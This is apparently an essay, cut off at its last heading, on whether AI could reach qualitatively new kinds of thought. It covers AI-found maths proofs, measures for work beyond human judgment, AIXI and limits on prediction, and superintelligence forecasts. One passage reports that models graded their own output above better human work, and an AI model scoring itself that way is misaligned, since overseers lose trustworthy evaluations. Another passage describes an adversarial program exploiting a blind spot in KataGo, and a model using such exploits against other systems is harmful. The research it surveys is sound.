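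Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that it took more than 18 years to raise the record rank of a curve from 28 to 29. In September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used a version of Claude to find curves with ranks of at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. Their prompt was fairly simple, although both knew the field well. About a month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

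The underlying idea dates from 2006, when Elkies sliced a higher-dimensional object called a K3 surface in a way that produced infinitely many promising curves. He and Klagsbrun searched these curves again for the 2024 record, according to Quanta Magazine. The magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted searches that raised the record to 32 also used Elkies's technique. This is pure exploration, because a human idea defined where to search and AI made the search much faster. Elkies soon regained the lead.

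### Hundreds of results at once

The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on about 370 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made headway on about 9% of them. One would expect this if the model succeeds only where existing ideas are enough, but it would also fit a model that sometimes finds new ideas. Distinguishing the two requires unpacking the proofs, as Dunn and Radziwiłł have been doing for just one of them.

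In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If a grid has a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, its *determinant* is ad − bc and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand multiplications. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

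Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs come with Lean versions. These settle whether the theorem is true, but not whether the proofs are combinational, exploratory or transformative. Two companies released proofs on the same day, which suggests the proofs are combinational, since this often happens when the pieces of a solution are already available. But it can also happen with transformative ideas, as when Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. The same two companies announced weaknesses in cryptography in December, but they are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of discovery these were.

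### Ordinary research

If these results came from a new way of thinking, it might also appear in other kinds of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of test scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

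This makes a general new kind of thought less likely, at least in publicly available models. It is weaker evidence about the unreleased models behind OpenAI's October results and the elliptic curves. Mathematics, unlike Epoch AI's tasks, also has a quick and certain way to find out that an attempt has failed. A model that has one good idea in a thousand can do well if a program throws out the other 999. In open-ended research the model has to reject the bad ideas itself, and judgment seems to be its weak point.

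People mostly reuse existing ideas too. A test of whether a model can replace a competent employee would probably not detect a concept that no employee has ever had, and the grader might mark the model down for using it.

### What to measure when nobody can judge the work

Epoch AI could grade the models because its staff knew what good work looked like. People could not grade a system this way if its work were better than they could recognise. Other AIs are not yet a safe substitute for human graders, since Epoch AI found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Evaluators would need measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

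**Contests between systems.** In a game, the winner is clear even if no one understands the moves. Rating systems use the results to place all players on one scale, on which a player with a lead of d points can expect a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points in a match. A lead of 400 points is worth about 91%, whether the players are beginners or far beyond any human, so the scale never runs out as long as there is room to improve.

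A program whose rating is far above the human level can still have serious gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes a program trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into misjudging groups of stones that form a circle. People then learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help, so KataGo evidently lacked an idea that an amateur can grasp.

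A rise in rating doesn't show whether the winner thinks differently or just calculates further. Evaluators could test this by giving the weaker system a growing handicap, such as ten times as long to think, then a hundred times, then a thousand, and seeing whether it catches up. Jones's exchange rate between training and thinking is a measurement of this kind. If extra time or extra copies stopped helping at some point, that would come very close to meeting the definition of a qualitative transition, and evaluators could detect it without understanding either player. However, the test requires a contest with a clear winner. If two systems argued over economic policy in front of a human jury, the contest might only measure which was more persuasive.

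**Machine-checked proof.** Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can verify the work of a very capable one. Rubinstein ran four checks on the original Riemann proof. He compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms that the theorems depend on, replayed everything through Lean's *kernel* (the small core program that accepts or rejects each step), and ran a second, independently written kernel. He found no errors. Aaronson notes that Lean has had bugs that let people "prove" that 0 = 1, which is one reason to use more than one kernel. He adds that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted yet, while several without one have.

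A person still has to read the theorem's statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines of Lean that state the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. In two places, the statement covers only zeros strictly to one side of a boundary. If it also included the boundary, it would cover zeros that are not on the critical line and would be false.

People can understand what such a theorem says because it uses concepts they already know. If an AI proved a theorem whose statement depended on ten thousand definitions it had invented, the proof checker's kernel would still accept the proof. That could confirm that the AI had found something new and true, but people might have almost no idea what the theorem was about. Proof checking also works only in mathematics, software and other areas where people can state claims with complete precision.

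Compression is one measure of a new concept, since a good concept lets people say the same thing in less space. For example, "7 × 1,000" replaces a thousand sevens and 999 plus signs. Evaluators could add an AI's new definition to a library of existing proofs and count how many of the proofs it shortens. If a single definition shortened proofs in many unrelated fields, it would be a powerful concept even if no human understood it. Of the three measures, compression comes closest to detecting what Boden calls transformation.

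Rubinstein reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help, posted a shorter version of the Riemann proof on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. But this shortened only one proof, and much of what was removed may have been repetition. It would be more interesting to test whether the chain of theta lifts makes other proofs shorter.

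The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store, so a model's loss measures compression. Loss can still measure models above the human level, but crossing that level may mean very little. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic.

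A major conceptual change can also reduce the size of compressed data very little. General relativity would improve only slightly on Newton's predictions for a table of the planets' positions, so someone who tracked only the total size of the compressed table could easily miss the change. To notice it, they would have to look at the small part of the data where the two theories' predictions differ, and they would usually need the new theory to know which part that is.

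Schut's chess study suggests another approach, with a machine as the student. Researchers could give the weaker version of AlphaZero more examples, training and time per move for the concepts it failed to learn. If it still couldn't use a concept that clearly helped the stronger version win, this would be the best evidence yet of a thought that a lesser mind cannot have. Researchers would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as badly chosen examples or a direction in the network that never represented a concept.

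## What theory can establish in advance

We can't experiment on a stronger mind until somebody builds one, but we might learn something sooner from theory. Nineteenth-century engineers, for example, knew from thermodynamics that no steam engine, whatever its design, could turn all of its heat into work.

### The ideal agent

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could produce its observations and rewards. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and AIXI drops any program that its observations contradict. It then chooses the action with the highest expected immediate and future reward under the remaining programs. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because learning more is worthwhile whenever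 it leads to more reward later.

Suppose AIXI receives the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The sequence could continue with the even numbers, or every number after 8 could be 17. If the program that generates the first sequence takes 20 bits and the program for the second takes 40, AIXI assigns the first about a million times the probability of the second.

No agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. A specialist can still do better in a particular environment. For example, a simple chess program would beat an AIXI that was still learning how the pieces move. AIXI also makes the fewest prediction errors on average, so its performance is an upper limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of data.

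No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine what every program outputs, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved that no method can always identify these programs. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

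A computer can approximate AIXI by running all programs up to some length for a limited time, and the approximation improves as the limits rise. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies the work by about 10^15. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect practical systems to depend on built-in assumptions that narrow the search. These assumptions help at first but later limit progress. A model restricted to certain hypotheses stops improving once it has found the best of them, however much computing power it gets, until someone changes the design. So although progress toward AIXI is smooth in theory, we might expect real progress to include plateaus and sudden escapes from them, and AIXI doesn't predict when these would occur.

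AIXI is also an odd model for minds that can copy and rewrite themselves. It considers only computable worlds, and because AIXI itself isn't computable, none of those worlds contains it. In 2025, theorists extended the framework to agents that can reason about themselves and about others like them, but that theory is still new.

### No simple recipe for a powerful predictor

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable prediction method can be nearly as short and general as AIXI's. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by making each digit the opposite of the program's prediction. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because the program plus an instruction to reverse its predictions is enough to generate it. A program that can learn to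 predict every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore be about n bits long itself.

Legg also proved that mathematicians can't certify the power of such programs beyond a certain point. If they could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one certifying a very powerful predictor, then print that predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which Legg had already shown to be impossible. He puts the cut-off at roughly 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of text, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

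The result is limited because Legg's standard requires a predictor to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, so a single contrived exception counts as failure. The sequences that cause failure also take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg shows that one simple predictor, given unlimited time, can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 300th digit, that allows about 10^90 steps. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a proof of what a powerful AI can learn, but it isn't evidence that the AI's abilities would surprise anyone who tested it.

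### Limits on every mind

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. No signal can travel faster than light. *Landauer's principle* sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. Other physical laws limit how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information it can hold.

These limits are far above the human brain. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres per second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle would be enough to erase nearly 10^22 bits per second. A common estimate is that the brain does about 10^15 operations per second. Each operation may erase many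 bits, but the brain would still be far below the limit.

Some mathematical limits are firmer than others. Turing proved that no single method can tell whether every program will stop, though people can often tell whether a particular one will. Computer scientists believe but haven't proved that many routing and scheduling problems have no fast exact solution. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is a stronger conjecture that the time needed to solve some of these problems must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among recent AI results. A forecaster should be careful about treating such a conjecture as a limit on a stronger mind.

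A limit can sometimes support a definite prediction. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and predicting the weather a year ahead would take measurements more than 10^54 times as accurate. No amount of intelligence would remove this limit. Some writers conclude from such examples that greater intelligence soon stops being useful. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that we have no reason to think humans are close to them.

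We can't use the limits to predict whether an ASI would have most of the abilities that people care about. Genewein and colleagues say, for example, that the limits don't show whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Perfect chess and very good chess

In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose a perfect first move in chess. Machines still can't play provably perfect chess, and Genewein and colleagues expect an ASI won't either. But a free program on a phone now beats every human. When the best programs play each other from the usual starting position, nearly every game is a draw, which suggests that a perfect player could gain little against them. Shannon's calculation did not help predict when a machine would beat the world champion, which happened 47 years later.

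Even perfect play can take less computation than the number of possible positions suggests. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but a Canadian team needed to examine only about 10^14 of them to solve the game in 2007.

The permanent of a grid of numbers is a similar case. If the VP ≠ VNP conjecture is true, there is no fast way to calculate the permanent exactly using addition and multiplication. But when no number in the grid is negative, a method from the early 2000s can approximate it to any desired accuracy, in time that grows as a fixed power of the grid's size. A proof that exact answers are infeasible is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger mind could do in practice. To forecast a real inability, we would need to know that good approximations are infeasible too.

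### Whether a good approximation exists

Genewein and colleagues argue that we often can't know in advance how good the approximations are or how much computing they take. For many problems, they suggest, the only way to learn this may be to find the approximations and run them. They support this argument with an idea that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1974.

Imagine describing a photograph of a rainy street to a friend in a short message. "A picture of rain" takes very few bits, and your friend can put the drops anywhere. With a longer message, you could describe the buildings too. Kolmogorov's *structure function* measures how much information is still missing after the best description of a given length:

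h(α) = the smallest possible value of log₂|S|

Here α is the number of bits allowed for the description, S is a set of pictures that fit the description, including yours, and |S| is the number of pictures in S. If eight pictures fit, your friend needs three more bits to pick out yours. As α increases, h falls, and it reaches zero when the description fits only one picture.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that this curve can have almost any downward shape, within some obvious constraints. They also showed that it is nearly the same as the curve that gives the total loss of the best possible predictor of each length. Loss here is the same negative logarithm that AI developers use for language models. The table gives two curves that the theorem allows for data a million bits long.

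| Longest predictor allowed (bits) | Loss on data A (bits) | Loss on data B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 250,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| 499,000 | 2,000 | 501,000 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

On data A, predictors improve steadily as they get longer. On data B, they only memorise, reducing loss by one bit for each bit of length, until a slightly longer predictor gets everything right. A forecaster who had seen only the first two rows for data B could not have foreseen this threshold effect.

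A computer can only approach these curves from above. As it runs more programs, it may find a better description, but it can never confirm that it has found the best one. So we may learn that a good approximation exists, but we can't conclude that there is none just because a long search hasn't found one.

The theorem shows what is possible for some data, not what is typical of text or the physical world. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, a later study of similar curves, found that averaging over many pieces of data partly removes their unusual behaviour. AI models learn from enormous mixtures of data, so their average loss could fall smoothly even if many pieces resembled data B. The theorem also measures a predictor by its length and ignores how long it takes to run, whereas AI developers mostly worry about running time. Vereshchagin and Vitányi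 warn against applying their results directly to ordinary statistical models, and describe the results as truths that hold "in a platonic world".

Some cases can still be handled without a general method. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi used ordinary compression software to estimate such curves for real data. The search was slow, but it worked well for compressing and denoising the data.

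Theorists can sometimes prove how good a fast approximation can be. In one problem, the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, where each condition holds if at least one of three yes-or-no choices goes a particular way. Random choices satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only when all three of its choices go the wrong way. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than this, even when some set of choices would satisfy every condition, unless the routing and scheduling problems have fast exact solutions. Forecasters need results like this, but few exist, and there are none for a task like curing a disease.

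Genewein and colleagues recommend extrapolating from measurements, as scaling laws do, and using theory as a supplement. They don't conclude that the abilities of an ASI are fundamentally unpredictable. The structure function is a good reason not to trust such an extrapolation completely, but we can't use it to determine how likely a sudden drop is.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

*Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vernor Vinge, is the uncertainty a weaker mind has about what a stronger one will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), says that the unpredictability of intelligence "is not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

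Suppose you can guess a much stronger chess player's next move half the time. Your chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is about one in a trillion. But if the player's rating is 800 points above its opponent's, you can still expect it to score about 99% of the points. A player who moved at random would be at least as hard to predict, and you would expect it to lose. These predictions are based on the players' past results, so they can fail against an opponent unlike any in the record, as happened when amateurs learned to trap the Go program KataGo.

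Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

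Yampolskiy's proof rules out very little. A person who predicted 99% of the decisions would not be as smart as the superintelligence if the other 1% were the hard ones. Yampolskiy accepts this, and allows that statistical forecasts could do better than chance. People can also predict a decision they couldn't work out themselves if they have a copy of the program and the same inputs, because they can run the copy first. The proof therefore applies at most to people without such a copy.

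It also concerns actions rather than kinds of ability, and unpredictable actions don't imply unpredictable abilities. Nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's moves, but everyone knew its ability was playing chess. Hardly anyone could have written a line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, though people had talked for years about machines that might prove it. Conversely, an engineer can work out every multiplication in a small language model from its parameters and still not know beforehand whether it can add three-digit numbers.

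To extend his argument from actions to kinds of ability, Yampolskiy would need a further premise, such as that nobody can describe an ability without having it, but that premise is false. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor worked out how a large quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of huge numbers, before anyone had built a computer that could run his method. So theorists can sometimes predict a new ability exactly, but only if they can think of the method themselves, which they can't do if the ability depends on concepts we don't have.

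### A physics of superintelligence

In *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, Chae (2026) tries to develop a theory that would predict when intelligence reaches a critical point, as Fermi's theory predicted when his nuclear pile would go critical. Chae argues that superintelligence is a separate phase that a mind enters, as water does when it freezes, and not just more of the intelligence we already have.

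The theory represents the state of a mind as a list of N numbers, x, which changes over time according to the equation

dx/dt = −G⁻¹(x)∇Φ(x) + R(x)

Φ keeps the overall level of activity close to a fixed value. G determines how strongly the system responds in different directions, and R is a feedback flow that keeps the state moving. If the state consisted of only three numbers, you could picture it as a point that settles onto the surface of a ball and then moves around on it.

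Chae then asks how quickly the system recovers from a small nudge. Nudges away from the surface fade quickly because the valley pulls the point back, while nudges along the surface fade very slowly. Chae counts a system as superintelligent if these slow directions make up a substantial share of all directions however large N gets, and the system still recovers quickly from nudges off the surface. In simulations with up to 960 numbers, the share of slow directions rose to over 99%. The rates at which nudges faded roughly followed a power law, which Chae takes as a sign of the critical behaviour that physicists see near phase changes.

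However, the main result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Φ depends only on the distance from the centre of the ball, so it resists movement in one direction and doesn't affect the other N − 1. With Chae's settings, and ignoring a small distortion that G adds, the fading rates in all N directions sum to 2. Chae counts a direction as slow if its rate is below 0.02, so at most 100 directions can be faster than that, whatever the feedback does. When N is 10,000, at least 99% of the directions must be slow. This guaranteed share rises gradually with N, so the calculation gives no particular size at which a mind would suddenly become superintelligent.

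Chae reports that the slow directions almost disappear without the feedback flow. This is puzzling because the equation then gives a fading rate of exactly zero along the surface, so a nudge along it should neither fade nor grow.

A more basic problem is that the simulated system performs no task. Ten thousand numbers circulating in this way would meet the criterion for superintelligence, even though they couldn't do simple arithmetic. Chae says that the criterion describes a kind of stability rather than performance on tasks, but then it needs some other connection to what people mean by intelligence.

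Chae promises testable predictions in the introduction, but the discussion never specifies a result that would count against the theory. Chae does think that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, don't generally reach the superintelligent phase, so the theory would seem to be wrong if a transformer came to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. Chae could still reply that the system was not superintelligent in the theory's sense, since performance isn't part of the definition.

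Researchers could test the idea by measuring the share of slow directions in a series of real AI models and checking whether it predicts which abilities the next model gains. Until someone finds such a relationship, researchers have a quantity to measure, as Fermi did, but no formula connecting it to a mind's abilities.

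## How forecasts should carry the uncertainty

Nobody can yet work out from theory at what point a qualitative change in intelligence would occur, but forecasters still publish dates for superintelligence. They can include a possible change in the calculation, widen the range of dates to allow for one, or ignore it. Most of the best-known forecasts leave it out of the calculation, though some then widen the range by judgment.

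### AI 2027 and the model that followed

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which a fictional company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They say that they set themselves an "impossible task" and that the story is one of many possible futures. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

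*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the numbers behind the story's last year. It estimates how long human researchers would need for each step without help from AI or additional training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Years with human researchers only (median) | 80% range (years) | AI's speed-up when the step begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 1.5 to 10 | 5 times |
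| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 times |

At 250 times the normal speed, 95 years of research takes less than five months. The speed-up grows during the step, so the simulation gives a median of about two months, with an 80% range from four days to more than a century.

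That range is extremely wide because Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the size of the step and how quickly research gets harder, not because they allowed for a new kind of thought. They define each milestone by extending a human scale. In a small survey, AI researchers guessed that choosing better experiments would by itself make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, measured in ratios, so it is worth 3.25², or about ten, of the best. A system that used concepts that humans can't grasp might pass every milestone, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether it has such concepts.

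Kokotajlo and Lifland come closer to modelling a change of kind in a disagreement with the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson mostly measures progress by how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old model. One can also measure how much more computing power an old algorithm would need to match a new model. If the old algorithm could never catch up, the answer is infinite, which is very close to the definition of a qualitative transition. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there might be "effectively infinite qualitative jumps" of this sort, so they put the returns to research at 4, much higher than Davidson's 1.2.

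A formula the team published later implies that each doubling of research speed would take 59% as long as the one before on their figure, and 89% as long on Davidson's. If the first doubling took a year and nothing else got in the way, unlimited doublings would fit into about two and a half years on their figure and nine on his. The team says the disagreement comes down mainly to intuition, and that they are wary of relying too strongly on mathematical models to predict qualitative changes.

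AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) measures ability by how rare it would be among people. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it, as rare as one person in about nine billion billion. This scale gives finite values to abilities far beyond any living person's, but only if some human brain could in principle have them. An ability that no human could have, however many were born, would be infinitely far up the scale.

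Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the model's results by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but made both very early and very late dates more likely, with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Widening the range is a reasonable response to ignorance, but a reader can't tell how much of the extra width is for mistakes in the model, data shortages or a qualitative change in intelligence.

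A forecast's probability curve can rise smoothly over time even if the forecaster expects a sudden change, because the date of the change is uncertain. A light bulb fails in an instant, but the chance that it has failed by a given day rises gradually. Kokotajlo makes the same point in a footnote about AI's time horizon, which might shoot up at a date nobody knows.

In November 2026 the model proved too confident about the speed of AI progress. METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance less than three months earlier. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

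### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, its research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does ten times as much work. They conclude that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

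MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the 25-fold figure by assuming that developers use all their gains to run more AIs at about the human level. They say they don't estimate the effect of improvements beyond that level, which could make growth much faster. To suggest how much faster, they note that people differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

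"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" discusses changes of kind separately, in a passage on "unknown unknowns" that follows a long list of challenges rapid progress would bring, such as new weapons and disputes over the rights of digital minds. The paper acknowledges that the list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, which "might be most of them", and that new concepts are even harder to predict than new technologies. As an illustration, it imagines everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 arriving by 1935. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. Even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of the decade's main problems.

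This is more candid than a wide range of dates, because readers learn what is missing. But the arithmetic doesn't account for "most of them". If we can't imagine most of the important developments, a century of progress at the old rate may be a poor unit for measuring them. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose improving decision-making in general, since that would help with problems nobody has identified.

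### How often technologies have jumped

A forecaster who can't model a transition might look up how often something similar has happened before. The best-known count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of sudden jumps in the history of technology. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the study began with about ninety suggestions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. It ended with 21 case studies and 38 trends.

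AI Impacts (2019) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record length for a bridge has risen by 10 metres a year, and after five years without a new record someone beats it by 600 metres. That is 60 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 55 years. AI Impacts points out that under this rule, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once doesn't count as a jump.

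*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Ten events met a stricter test, which required a jump of more than a century and a clear break with the earlier trend.

These figures are too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts warns that this probably skews its cases heavily. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate, using 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have had a big jump, and the author assumes that a third of these would pass the stricter test, though even that may be too many.

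| What counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 | 53% |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Technologies with an apparent big jump | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Technologies with a large, clear jump | about 4 of 50 | 8% |

None of these shares is the chance of a jump in a given decade. If people had followed each of the 50 technologies for a century, 8% would come to a chance of less than 1% per decade.

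It is also doubtful that they apply to minds. The researchers measured progress on scales that people had already defined, so a jump of a hundred years can mean much more of the same thing. And a new kind of thing may not register as a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was slower than a train, so it would not appear on a graph of the fastest way to travel. Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's growth modes applies here too, because human brains barely changed over the period these trends cover.

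### Counting tenfold increases as trials

We can also estimate the chance from AI's own history. Treat each tenfold rise in effective compute as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of producing a qualitative transition. Before seeing any results, suppose every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Laplace worked out what follows. After n trials with s transitions, the chance of one in the next trial is

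(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose 10 trials have passed without a transition. The chance that the next trial also passes without one is 11/12. If it does, the chance rises to 12/13 for the second trial, and then to 13/14 for the third. Multiplying the three gives 11/14, so the chance of at least one transition in the next three trials is 3/14, or 21%. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, three trials would take about three years.

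If one of the 10 trials did produce a transition, the same calculation gives 10/12 × 11/13 × 12/14, or about 60%, for no transition in the next three. The chance of at least one is then about 40%, and with two past transitions it is about 55%.

The probability we forecast for a transition depends on which past transitions we count. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which is seven trials if each tenfold increase is one trial. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about law and science. No practical number of copies of GPT-2 could have done that, so a transition probably happened between them. But people could already answer such questions, so a forecaster who counts only transitions to abilities beyond ours would say there have been none. A forecaster who counts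 the change from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would get nearly twice the probability from the same facts.

The size of each trial matters much less. Counting doublings instead of tenfold rises changes the estimate from 21% to 23%. The starting point matters more, since a history of 20 trials without a transition lowers the estimate from 21% to 12.5%.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the chance stays the same. Someone who treated each layer of Fermi's pile as a trial would have said, just before it went critical, that the next layer had less than a 2% chance of starting a chain reaction. Each layer that didn't start one would have made them more confident that none ever would, though each layer brought the pile closer. The formula could also give too high a chance. If Deutsch is right about universality, no number of further trials will produce a thought that people could never understand. People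 who disagree about transitions disagree about whether the next three trials will resemble the last ten, and using the formula means assuming that they will.

### Whether forecasters have been wrong about speed or kind

Forecasters' past mistakes might show how far to trust them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

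Todd also graded his own forecasts. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. Two of his formal forecasts fell outside his ranges, and both were much too slow. He says this was mainly because he wasn't sure the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and because he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

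Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were 20 points too low. Forecasts for a single year may be easier, and people may have got better at them.

*AI 2027* has been too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. But Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

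These are all errors about speed. The forecasters knew what each test measured but got the score or the date wrong. We can infer very little from such errors about whether an unfamiliar kind of ability will appear. They are relevant to when one might appear, because if effective compute grows faster than expected, the next three trials will end sooner.

Mathematics is the exception. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September 2026, and that it proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and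 "genuinely novel insights". That is closer to an error of kind, because he expected a boundary between two sorts of thinking, and AI either crossed it quickly or never met one.

Todd's mistake should make us more suspicious of claims that AI can't pass some boundary below or near the best human work, but it is weak evidence about boundaries above that level. We can't yet say whether Todd underestimated the number of transitions or imagined one that doesn't exist, because mathematicians are still working out how novel the recent proofs are.

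### Stating a chance of something unnamed

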